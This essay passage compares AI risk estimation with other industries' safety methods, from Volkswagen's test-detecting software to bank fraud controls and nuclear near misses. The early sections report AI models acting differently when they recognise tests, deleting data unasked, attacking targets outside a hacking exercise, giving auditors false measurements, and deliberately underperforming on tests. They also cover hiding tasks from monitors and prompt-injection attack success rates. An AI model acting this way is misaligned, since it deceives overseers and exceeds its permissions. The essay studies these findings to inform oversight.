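Other research suggests that recognising a test does affect behaviour. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) summarises studies in which models that mentioned being in a test also refused more requests and got inflated safety scores. That correlation could just reflect which prompts look like tests, but the paper also cites experiments in which researchers altered a model's internal representation of being in a test, and its willingness to help with harmful requests changed.

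Counting how often models mention being tested probably misses some cases in which they distinguish tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it examined made this distinction internally, and a model can do so without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which experimented on 37 openly available models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measure.

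OpenAI has tried to make its tests more like real use. It had GPT-6 Astra use simulated tools to redo the last step of 54,218 past tasks that OpenAI staff had given to a coding agent. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original work, which came from a mix of models. With those figures for r and f, the failure rate in use would be only about 10% higher than in the simulation. The correction would be larger if Astra also recognised tests without mentioning it.

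### What misbehaviour have testers found?

In the same simulation, OpenAI found 34 serious cases of misbehaviour by Astra (0.063% of tasks), compared with 73 (0.135%) by an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, counted as serious if a reasonable user would not expect it and would strongly object to it. After OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model had mentioned a possible test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious cases than GPT-5.6 Sol.

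Most of the misbehaviour that companies have seen in ordinary work served the user's task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that the model worked around restrictions to finish the user's task in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. Anthropic's monitoring found no long-term deception. Anthropic also reported that an earlier model, Mythos 5, occasionally acted recklessly to achieve a user's goals, with internal signs that the model registered these actions as transgressions.

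Rates are much higher in tests that put a model under pressure. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra very hard simulated hacking exercises. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out. It often considered that the setting might be simulated, and the institute does not yet know how much this affected Astra's actions. The institute found no cases of Astra sabotaging safety research. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* (Apollo Research, 2025) found that GPT-5 sometimes gave auditors false measurements or deliberately did badly on a test to avoid losing abilities. GPT-5 deceived less often than an earlier model, o3.

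A model that misbehaves 12% of the time in an exercise designed to tempt it might do so only 0.01% of the time in everyday work. But the results support the second step of the argument from agency, because the same model behaved very differently depending on its instructions and the obstacles it faced. There is much less evidence that current models pursue lasting goals of their own.

### Volkswagen and rogue traders

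Ordinary industries have also sold products that behave differently when tested. Volkswagen fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Repeating the laboratory test would only have made regulators more confident that the cars met the limit.

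In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published emissions tests of three diesel cars on ordinary roads. The two Volkswagens were far over the emissions limit, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. The European Union began requiring road tests in 2017, and new diesel cars have since become much cleaner in everyday driving. Road tests work well because a car's software has little to distinguish them from normal driving. For AI, the closest equivalents are monitoring real use and replaying past tasks, as OpenAI did. Volkswagen's engineers had designed the software to cheat, so there were people and documents to investigate, but an AI model might learn similar behavior in training without anyone intending it.

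Banks have to control traders who know how the controls work. In 1995 Nick Leeson lost £827 million and bankrupted Barings, where he ran both the trading and the office that recorded the trades. Touzet and colleagues note that banks estimate losses from fraud by modelling how often fraud occurs and how much is lost. Very large frauds are too rare for this to work well, and in 2017 international regulators decided that banks should stop using their own models to decide how much capital to hold against such losses.

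Banks rely more on organisational controls. They separate trading from record-keeping, confirm trades with the other party, and make traders take two weeks off in a row while a colleague handles their positions. These controls work only if someone follows up on warning signs. Société Générale's systems raised more than 70 alerts about Jérôme Kerviel before his trades cost the bank €4.9 billion in 2008, but staff accepted his explanations.

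### Hackers and terrorists

In computer security, Touzet and colleagues find that models based on past data soon go out of date because companies often keep quiet about break-ins and attackers change their methods. Security teams therefore often rank flaws by how much damage they could do, leaving aside how likely an attack is. They also pay people to attack their systems.

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read. Anthropic's tests of these attacks show why testing against a fixed list isn't enough. On a benchmark of known attacks, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 1.0% of the time. The security company Gray Swan also trained an automated attacker on 40 programming scenarios, and it succeeded in 9% of its attempts. A stronger version, trained for longer, succeeded in 57% of attempts on the same scenarios against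 the same product. An extra layer of protection cut this rate to 13%.

The 57% success rate is pessimistic, because real attackers can seldom practise on the exact system they mean to attack. All the successful attacks also went through an older model, which takes over when a safety filter flags a request. Still, the rate rose sixfold because the attacker improved, so a failure rate means little without a description of the attacker. Computer security hasn't made break-ins rare, and its more dependable methods limit the damage they do, for example by restricting what each account can reach and keeping backups.

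Terrorism analysts once calculated risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence, with a fixed probability for the threat. In 2008 a committee of the US National Research Council criticised the government's bioterrorism assessment for assigning fixed probabilities to attackers' choices, and recommended models in which attackers respond to defences.

Suppose a city has one patrol and two stations, and the patrol stops any attack at the station it is guarding. An attack would kill 30 people at the main station or 10 at the smaller one. All past attacks were at the main station, so a planner who follows the base rate keeps the patrol there. An attacker who notices will go to the other station and kill 10. If the patrol instead spends a share q of its time at the main station, at unpredictable hours, the expected deaths are:

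- 30 × (1 − q) for an attack on the main station
- 10 × q for an attack on the smaller one

These are equal when q is 75%, and the attacker can then expect to kill 7.5 people at either station. Since 2007, police at Los Angeles airport have used software based on this idea to schedule checkpoints. The software's effect on terrorism is hard to measure because attacks are so rare.

There is better evidence that attackers switch targets. Hijackings fell sharply after American airports began screening all passengers in 1973, but the economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found that other kinds of hostage-taking increased. Counting hijackings alone would exaggerate how much the screening helped.

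### Invasive species and pathogens

Living things can adapt to control measures without planning anything. In 1935 Australian officials brought about 100 cane toads from Hawaii, bred them, and released roughly 2,400 of their offspring to eat beetles in sugar plantations. The toads barely affected the beetles, and there are now more than 200 million toads. Those at the edge of their range evolved longer legs and spread faster than their ancestors, so estimates of their future spread based on early records were too low.

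Removing an established species is rarely possible, so Australia screens plants before import, using 49 questions about their traits and history. Studies suggest that this kind of screening rejects about 90% of serious invaders and 10% of harmless plants. If 100 of 10,000 proposed plants would become invaders, screening would keep out 90 invaders and 990 harmless plants. That is worthwhile if keeping out one invader is worth more than admitting 11 harmless plants. One of the best predictors is whether a plant has become a weed in another country, but regulators have no such record for an AI model before its first release.

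Using a drug against a pathogen can change how often the drug fails. At one London hospital, the share of staphylococcus infections that resisted penicillin rose from 14% in 1946 to 59% in 1948. Doctors responded to resistance with surveillance, new drugs and combinations of drugs. Roughly one tuberculosis bacterium in a million resists the drug isoniazid by chance, and one in 100 million resists rifampicin. A patient with a billion bacteria probably has some that resist each drug, but has only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of having one that resists both. Combined treatment cures most patients, although resistant strains have spread where people could not finish it.

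Multiplying the probabilities of resistance to each drug works because mutations are random, and a mutation that defeats one drug doesn't help against the other. An attacker who can plan may try to defeat both safeguards or look for a weakness they share. Biology is therefore a good source of methods for hazards that adapt, but it can make layers of protection look more reliable than they would be against a capable AI system with harmful aims.

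### Is agency a matter of degree?

One objection to the argument is that agency comes in degrees. A thermostat has a little, a self-driving car has more, and a human trader has more than either. Ordinary industries have become safer even though they have always employed people, who cut corners and sometimes commit fraud. On this view, controlling AI is a problem of engineering and organisation. Narayanan and Kapoor argue much the same when they recommend audits, monitoring and automatic shut-offs.

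Recent experience gives this view some support. Anthropic found that some training exercises had accidentally rewarded its model for guessing passwords, and that the behaviour had spread to other settings. It removed those exercises from future training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company paused some training for two weeks after an incident involving its models and the AI company Hugging Face, and used the pause to strengthen isolation and monitoring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in a test based on that incident, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. Both companies consider the current danger small. Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low" before similar incidents made it less certain.

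Critics doubt that fixing one behaviour at a time solves the underlying problem. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that OpenAI suppressed the serious misbehaviour it was looking for, citing as evidence that minor misbehaviour remained almost as common as before. OpenAI's published figures don't fit that evidence well, since minor cases fell from 19.5% of tasks to 13.6%, a drop of about 30%. But the essay is right that a clean result on a test modelled on one incident is weak evidence of how the model behaves in other situations. OpenAI added a similar warning to its system card six days after release.

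A more serious reply is that the good record comes only from systems that were too weak to hide much. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol and, when told to, can deliberately do badly on tests without detection. If it did so secretly, "we would likely be unable to catch it", the company wrote in a passage that Transformer quotes. Anthropic likewise found Mythos 5.1 to be among the best models it had tested at completing hidden tasks. In these experiments researchers told the models to hide something, so the results show ability and not inclination. But they make falling numbers harder to interpret:

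cases found = cases that occur × share that monitors catch

OpenAI's monitor identified misbehaviour by reading the models' reasoning. If it caught 90% of Sol's serious cases, the drop from 73 detected cases for Sol to 34 for Astra could mean that Astra misbehaved about half as often, or that it misbehaved just as often and the monitor caught only 42% of its cases. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* calls it "exactly the scary combination" when a model appears to behave well and is also getting better at hiding.

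This can't explain all of the improvement. In Apollo's labelling task, testers can check the labels against the data, and the share of runs with false labels fell from 36% for Sol to 0.17% for Astra. So the engineering view fits current systems reasonably well. That view becomes less secure as models get better at recognising tests and hiding what they do, and companies can measure both abilities.

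### Which industry methods still work?

A method is more likely to work on an AI system that pursues goals if it limits what the system can do, regardless of its goals. Separating duties, for example, works on both honest and dishonest traders. Touzet and colleagues give a strict example from the US Navy, which certifies submarines on verifiable measurements and tests and does not accept estimated probabilities as evidence.

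Methods that measure behaviour need to change. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR judges in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that repeating such company-wide assessments is much more promising than examining a single model when it goes on sale.

| Industry method | Does it survive agency? | Why |
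|---|---|---|
| Separating duties and restricting access | Yes | It limits the damage whatever the system's aims, if the restrictions hold |
| Reporting and investigating incidents | Yes | Outside testers have found problems that companies' own tests missed |
| Testing before release | With changes | Tests must resemble real use, and developers should report how often models recognise them |
| Attacking a system to find weaknesses | With changes | Attackers must adapt, because fixed lists of attacks go out of date |
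| Layers of safeguards | With changes | The layers must have different weaknesses |
| Approval of a design at one point in time | With changes | Assessors must return regularly and look at the whole company |
| Multiplying failure rates in a fault tree | No, for deliberate actions | A system that plans can look for whatever the safeguards have in common |
| Extending a clean record to more capable systems | No | A new model may recognise tests that older ones did not |

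Methods that fail for deliberate actions can still work for ordinary mistakes. A model that misreads a date on an invoice will probably do so about as often whether or not anyone is checking, so a company can estimate that error rate from a few thousand examples. Anthropic accepts that some harmful behaviours may be too rare for any feasible number of tests to measure. For those, a company has to rely on limiting what the system can reach.

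## Do speed, copying, generality and irreversible harm break the comparison?

Even without agency, an AI system could differ from an aircraft or a medicine in ways that undermine safety methods. AI models improve quickly, identical copies run in many places, a single model has thousands of uses, and some harms people fear would be permanent. Each feature conflicts with an assumption established industries make, but each also has a partial match in a technology that governments already regulate.

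### Approval times and the pace of AI

Slow safety approval makes sense when products change slowly. The US Federal Aviation Administration typically takes five to nine years to certify a new type of aircraft. The Food and Drug Administration aims to decide on an ordinary new drug within ten months of accepting the application, but the human trials before that usually take six years or more.

AI companies replace their models within months. Between 19 November 2025 and 10 April 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added results for four successive OpenAI models, from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to GPT-5.4. Each measurement takes at least a week or two, because METR runs about 1,000 attempts and people check suspicious successes for cheating. When METR next updated the results in May, it had no figure for GPT-5.5.

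METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, by fitting a curve to its results on more than a hundred software tasks:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and k sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months. The growth during an approval is then:

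growth = 2^(approval time / doubling time)

If an approval takes two years, that is six doublings, a factor of 64. If a company applied with a model that could do two-hour tasks, the newest models would be doing 128-hour tasks, more than three weeks of full-time work, by the time it got permission. With METR's older doubling time of seven months, the factor would be about 11 and the tasks about 22 hours long.

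The doubling time is fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But small errors compound, so over two years a doubling time 10% longer or shorter than four months would give a factor of 44 or 102 instead of 64.

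The meaning of a factor of 64 is less clear. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. That easier stretch can't explain the recent doublings, because GPT-5's time horizon had already passed two hours in August 2025. METR also warned that measurements above 16 hours from its older set of tasks are unreliable, so the 128 hours in the example is an extrapolation.

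Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that these tasks are much tidier than real work. He compared time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's records of how their staff use AI. At 80% reliability, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. Naam lists possible replies, including that Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies and that some real tasks may be impossible for anyone. His evidence is a good reason to expect less from AI at work, but it only partly removes the problem for regulators. If ability at real work doubled once a year, it would still grow fourfold during a two-year approval.

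Approval would still be worth something, because a frozen AI model, like an approved medicine, doesn't become less safe just because a rival develops a better one. But attackers would use newer models against its safeguards, and few customers would want a product two years out of date. Companies would have a strong reason to avoid the approval process.

Flu vaccines offer one way around this. Manufacturers change the virus strains in them almost every year, and American regulators accept the new version without another large trial because they have already approved the manufacturing process. A regulator could similarly approve an AI company's development process and check each new model more briefly. This works for vaccines because each year's version differs from the last in a known and limited way. A new AI model may have abilities that nobody predicted, so a regulator would need to do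 a full review whenever tests showed a large jump in abilities.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

AI models increasingly help to build their successors, which aircraft don't do. If this makes progress accelerate, a regulator can't rely even on AI's own recent trend to predict its future pace.

In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026) says in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a small METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The estimate is based on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95%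 confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what that would require. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The argument has three steps:

1. Progress comes from better methods and from more computing power. If AI speeds up only the methods, they must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
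2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers' work must speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
3. Each discovery makes the next one harder, so keeping up the new pace takes still more, perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times, which fits. This is weak support, because people are poor judges of how much a tool helps them, and the second step depends on a very simple economic model.

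Google DeepMind had reported in October that its own progress had not sped up significantly. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* explains that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's capability index had risen at a steady rate. In late November, though, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building new models a major factor in its recent gains. Both statements can be true, because a lab may need more and more help from AI just to keep up its old pace if new ideas are getting harder to find.

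The two companies may differ. But when METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts METR's conclusion but notes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump and no lasting change in pace. Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

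The speed-up may also be limited to work that a computer can check. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. In one of METR's newer tests, AI models designed evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Work that needs this kind of judgement could hold back the rest of the research.

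The dispute hardly matters to someone planning a two-year approval, because doubling every four months is already too fast. It matters much more for forecasts. If Anthropic's apparent speed-up applied to time horizons, they would double every two months and grow 4,096-fold in two years instead of 64-fold. Thresholds are also hard to apply when progress is this fast. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

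### Twice as many software flaws

Among ordinary fields, computer security comes closest to AI's speed, and AI made it even faster in 2026. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that the number of flaws recorded that year had passed 100,000 by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

Repairs have not kept up with the software flaws that AI finds. According to Infosecurity Magazine, VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Only about 4% of the total had a recorded fix, although some reports were probably too recent for anyone to have acted on them.

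The number of recorded flaws more than doubled and the way people found them changed, yet the share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%. A forecast of that share based on the old rate would have been right. Past frequencies can therefore remain useful after a sudden change of speed.

The steady 1.4% share is less reassuring about harm. At that rate, attackers exploit 700 of 50,000 recorded flaws and 1,400 of 100,000. If they had been able to exploit only a fixed number, the share would have halved as the total doubled. It stayed the same, so the number they exploited must have grown about as fast as the number recorded. The share also excludes attacks that nobody has noticed yet and doesn't measure how much damage each attack did.

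### One model in many places

A car insurer can predict its yearly claims quite well because drivers mostly crash independently. When thousands of firms use the same AI model, they are prone to common-cause failure because every copy has the same faults.

If an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million because of an AI error, it should expect $100 million in claims a year. If the errors are independent, the total will nearly always be between $70 million and $130 million, and the insurer can hold enough money to pay. If all the errors come from one shared fault, there is a 99% chance of no claims and a 1% chance of $10 billion in claims. Each firm's base rate is the same in both cases, so the insurer can't work out from it which kind of total to prepare for.

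Copying also makes a track record less informative than it looks. If n users' failures have a correlation of ρ with one another, the record is worth about as much as this number of independent cases:

effective number of cases = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between users' outcomes is 0.01, 10,000 users provide about as much evidence as 99 independent users. Adding another million would raise that number only to about 100. A developer could truthfully advertise a year without failures across 10,000 customers and have about as much evidence about shared faults as a company with 100 unrelated customers.

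Using several suppliers helps less than one might hope. Elliot Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that when two language models both got a question wrong on one set of tests, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

Shared software is the closest comparison. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the machines had to be repaired by hand, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. One estimate put the losses of the largest American companies at $5.4 billion, of which insurance covered at most a fifth. CrowdStrike now releases such updates in stages, and AI developers could do the same with new models. Staged release catches faults that appear quickly, but not those that stay hidden until every customer has the model, such as a weakness that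 an attacker discovers a year later.

Banks can also fail together, but often for a different reason. In September 2008, an American money market fund that held $785 million of Lehman Brothers' debt could no longer repay its investors in full. Within a week, investors withdrew about $300 billion from similar funds, many of which owned no Lehman debt at all. One failure caused the next, whereas copies of a faulty model can fail at the same moment without affecting each other. AI agents that trade or negotiate with one another could fail in both ways. Since the crisis, regulators have made the most interconnected banks hold extra capital, and they could set stricter requirements for the most widely used AI models.

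### Why some insurers exclude AI

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that the insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. WR Berkley's proposed wording would exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance.

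Insurers gave two main reasons. One was that nobody can explain or predict what the models will produce. An underwriter at Mosaic called the models "too much of a black box". The other was that the same error could be repeated at many companies. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company, but not an error by one AI provider that caused 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once.

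Some insurers cover AI risks instead of excluding them. A policy sold through Lloyd's of London since 2025 pays out if an AI product performs much worse than it did when the insurer first tested it. This is easier to price because it covers one product with a measurable error rate. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly whether to allow exclusions, and to require leading AI companies that sell to the state to have explicit cover for AI risks.

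The exclusions are evidence that insurers can't price shared AI losses, but they don't prove that AI is unlike every ordinary industry. American home insurance has long excluded nuclear accidents, and in 1957 Congress limited the liability of reactor owners and promised public money because private insurers would cover only part of a large accident. Many insurers stopped covering terrorism after the attacks of September 2001, until the government agreed to share the losses. In both cases insurers lacked a useful record and feared very large losses, and the government made the risk insurable without a reliable base rate.

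### A product without a fixed purpose

To certify a product, someone has to say what it should do. Neither a calculator nor a chatbot can be tested on every possible input, but a calculator has a complete specification because the rules of arithmetic determine the right answer to every sum. An inspector has no such specification for a chatbot, since no comparable rules cover every request people might make.

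A general-purpose model also has no single failure rate, because it has no fixed purpose. If a model fails at 0.1% of programming tasks and 5% of legal ones, its overall failure rate is 0.59% when a tenth of its tasks are legal and 2.55% when half are, and that share can change while the model stays the same. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so good results in one field are weak evidence about another.

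Dave and colleagues simulated what happens when tests and users value different things. They described each AI company's model by its ability in six areas, including coding, communication and safety. A test score is then a weighted sum of these abilities, and so is a customer's satisfaction, but with different weights. With invented numbers and only two areas, consider a model that rates 0.9 for coding and 0.5 for safety:

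- A test that gives coding 80% of the weight scores it at 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82.
- A hospital that gives safety 80% of the weight would value it at 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58.

In the simulation, keeping the test questions secret narrowed the gap between scores and satisfaction on most tests but widened it on a few. Dave and colleagues present this as a hypothesis to check against real markets. The underlying arithmetic, which shows that no single set of weights can suit every user, is more certain.

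A chemical manufacturer can't foresee every use of a solvent. European law therefore makes companies that register large amounts of a hazardous chemical describe its uses and the precautions for each. A customer with another use in mind generally has to tell the supplier or assess the danger themselves. Chemicals are the closest match to general-purpose AI models, and AI developers could publish a similar list of assessed uses. One difference is that an AI model's behaviour depends on its instructions, while a solvent is equally poisonous in every factory.

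Governments and insurers set standards for wiring and appliances rather than approving each use of electricity, and a circuit breaker cuts the current whatever the owner has plugged in. Limits on an AI agent's spending or access work similarly. But electricity harms people mainly through shock and fire, and a circuit breaker only has to detect a few physical signs of danger, whereas a harmful request to an AI can have exactly the same text as a harmless one.

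A company that builds a general-purpose operating system into a medical device has to show that the whole device is safe, but regulators do not certify the operating system itself for medical use. If they treated AI the same way, they would certify a tool for reading scans, which has a specific purpose to test against, rather than the model inside it. This leaves a gap when a doctor asks a general chatbot about a patient, because nobody has built a medical product that would need certification.

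The EU's AI Act tries to cover both situations. It regulates certain uses of AI, such as hiring, and separately requires developers to evaluate the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks. Because these models have no single job to be tested on, evaluators can test whether they can do particular dangerous things, which requires a list of dangers but not a list of uses.

### When the first accident could be the last

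Airlines could learn from crashes because the industry survived them, but an accident that killed everyone or permanently took power away from people would leave nobody able to correct the mistake. This problem arises only for the worst outcomes. For most harms from AI, records of errors, fraud and outages can improve safety as they do in other industries.

If a disaster can happen only once, the total risk over time is what matters. A constant risk of 1% a year comes to about 39% over 50 years. If the yearly risk starts at 1% and halves every decade, the 50-year total is about 13%, and it never rises above 14% however long the period. A small yearly risk is therefore tolerable only if it keeps falling, and something other than the disaster has to make it fall.

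Near misses have done this for nuclear weapons. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One went through most of the steps needed to explode, and a government engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had kept it from exploding. The United States has acknowledged 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. By the calculation used for rare drug side effects, that record rules out only a risk above about 9% per accident. The accidents helped engineers find weak points far more than they helped them estimate the danger. After two crashes scattered radioactive material in Spain and Greenland, the United States stopped routinely flying bombers with nuclear weapons on board.

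Engineers have also designed to limits that no accident record could have confirmed. In 1968 the American military required that a weapon in an accident have less than a one in a million chance of exploding with a nuclear yield. Engineers could design for this because they understood how the explosives and electrical parts behave under heat and impact. AI developers have near misses to study, but they lack a comparable theory of how their systems behave.

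Pathogens are a closer match in one respect, because neither a virus that has spread nor an AI model that people have downloaded can be recalled. The SARS virus escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004, and health officials contained it each time. Society could survive those accidents and learn from them. That might not be true if a virus engineered to spread more easily escaped, so scientists have sometimes acted before any accident. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause in some experiments that combined DNA from different species. They met at Asilomar in California the next year and agreed on containment rules, which governments later relaxed as the work proved safe. In December 2024, 38 scientists urged their colleagues not to create "mirror" bacteria, which nobody has yet made. Their molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life,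 and the bacteria might escape immune defences.

These precedents show that people can act without a base rate, but not that they usually succeed. According to a study Hatz describes, the physicist Leó Szilárd had limited or ambiguous success at best when he tried to persuade other scientists to keep nuclear fission research secret before anyone had built a bomb. Even after Hiroshima, when everyone knew what the weapon could do, the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control, apparently because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The biologists at Asilomar had an easier task because few laboratories could do the work and no large industry depended on continuing it. Today's AI companies are in a position more like that of the nuclear powers.

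### How much each feature weakens each comparison

The table ranks the four features for each use of a comparison, with 1 for the feature that weakens the comparison most. The rankings are judgements, and someone concerned only with everyday errors would put irreversible harm last in every column.

| Feature | Estimating a probability | Predicting how fast effects arrive | Borrowing safety practices |
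|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Copying | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Generality | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Irreversible harm | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Irreversible harm is the biggest obstacle to estimating a probability, because there are no past cases to count and no later ones to correct the estimate. Speed is the next biggest, since most of the record concerns models that companies have already replaced, although the software flaws show that some frequencies persist from one model to the next. With copying, forecasters can still measure each user's risk, but those measurements don't reveal the chance of a large shared loss. Forecasters can handle much of the problem of generality by estimating a separate rate for each use.

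The pace of capability gains matters most for predicting how soon AI's effects will arrive, particularly if AI is accelerating its own development. Copying avoids the manufacturing delays that slowed the spread of cars and electric motors, but forecasters can allow for this by comparing AI with other software. Generality is less of a problem for predicting timing because electricity and computers were general-purpose too. Whether a harm is irreversible has little to do with how soon it occurs.

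Generality is the biggest obstacle to borrowing safety practices, because it affects routine harms as well as catastrophes and means certifiers have no complete specification to work from. Irreversible harm rules out learning from the worst accidents, but it is still possible to study near misses, use containment and set limits in advance. Regulators can partly cope with speed by approving a company's process and giving approvals an expiry date. Copying is the easiest to manage, since software companies already release updates in stages and customers can keep a way to work without AI.

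## How can a dispute over the right reference class be settled?

A feature such as copying can be a good reason to reject a reference class, but people also reject classes because they dislike the base rate. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, argued for years about how to tell these reasons apart. Both expected machine intelligence to be extremely important, but they disagreed about what anyone could learn about it from past cases.

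### Hanson and Yudkowsky on the outside view

In a mailing-list message titled *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) argued that no outside view could predict when AI would arrive, because no past situation was similar enough. Hanson had suggested collecting earlier predictions of events that people called unlike anything before, and counting how many came true. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson could already guess the answer when he chose that class, and asked why he shouldn't use all predictions about technology instead, or predictions by people whose names end in N. Kahneman's textbook team, by contrast, had an obvious class, and an expert could tell them what had happened to similar teams. Hanson (2005), replying under the same title, argued that intuition about details is so often bad that even a crude outside view usually improves on it.

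Hanson (2008), in *Outside View of Singularity*, tried such a forecast. He treated the arrival of AI as the next in a series of four jumps in growth, which began with animal brains, humans, farming and industry. These are his figures, as Yudkowsky later quoted them, with the ratios worked out:

| Growth mode | What grew | Doubling time | Times faster than the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | Brain size | 34 million years | |
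| Hunting | Human population | 230,000 years | 148 |
| Farming | Farming population | 860 years | 267 |
| Industry | The economy | 15 years | 57 |

Dividing 15 years by these ratios gives a next doubling time of between three weeks and three months. Hanson himself forecast a week to a month. He also thought that each jump had given those who started it less of an advantage over everyone else than the jump before. Britain began the Industrial Revolution, for example, but the rest of Western Europe soon shared in it. He therefore expected AI to cause only moderate inequality, and thought it unlikely that a single AI in somebody's basement would take over the world. He warned readers to expect excuses for why the next jump would be an exception.

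Hanson's series is closer to an analogy than to a reference class, because it contains only three ratios, and they compare brain sizes with populations and populations with economies. Hanson had been more cautious in *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (1998), where he wrote that the record of world output "weakly suggests" a new, much faster mode within a century.

Yudkowsky replied with a dialogue, *The Outside View's Domain* (2008). It starts from the argument in Plato's *Phaedo* that, just as waking and sleeping come from each other, the living must come from the dead, so souls must survive death. An invented character, Phaecrinon, objects that dying is not much like falling asleep. Plato accuses him of making excuses, like a software manager who insists that his project is special. Phaecrinon then suggests that a life might be more like a candle, which burns down and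 doesn't relight itself. Plato finds the comparison with sleep self-evident, and neither can show that the other is wrong.

In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Phaecrinon concludes that the outside view works when people have done the same kind of task many times, with the same causes and difficulties. When the causes differ, he prefers to argue about how the thing works, because people can at least test claims about causes. Plato fairly objects at the end that two people who agree about causes may both be wrong, and that either of two conflicting reference classes might still predict better than their theory.

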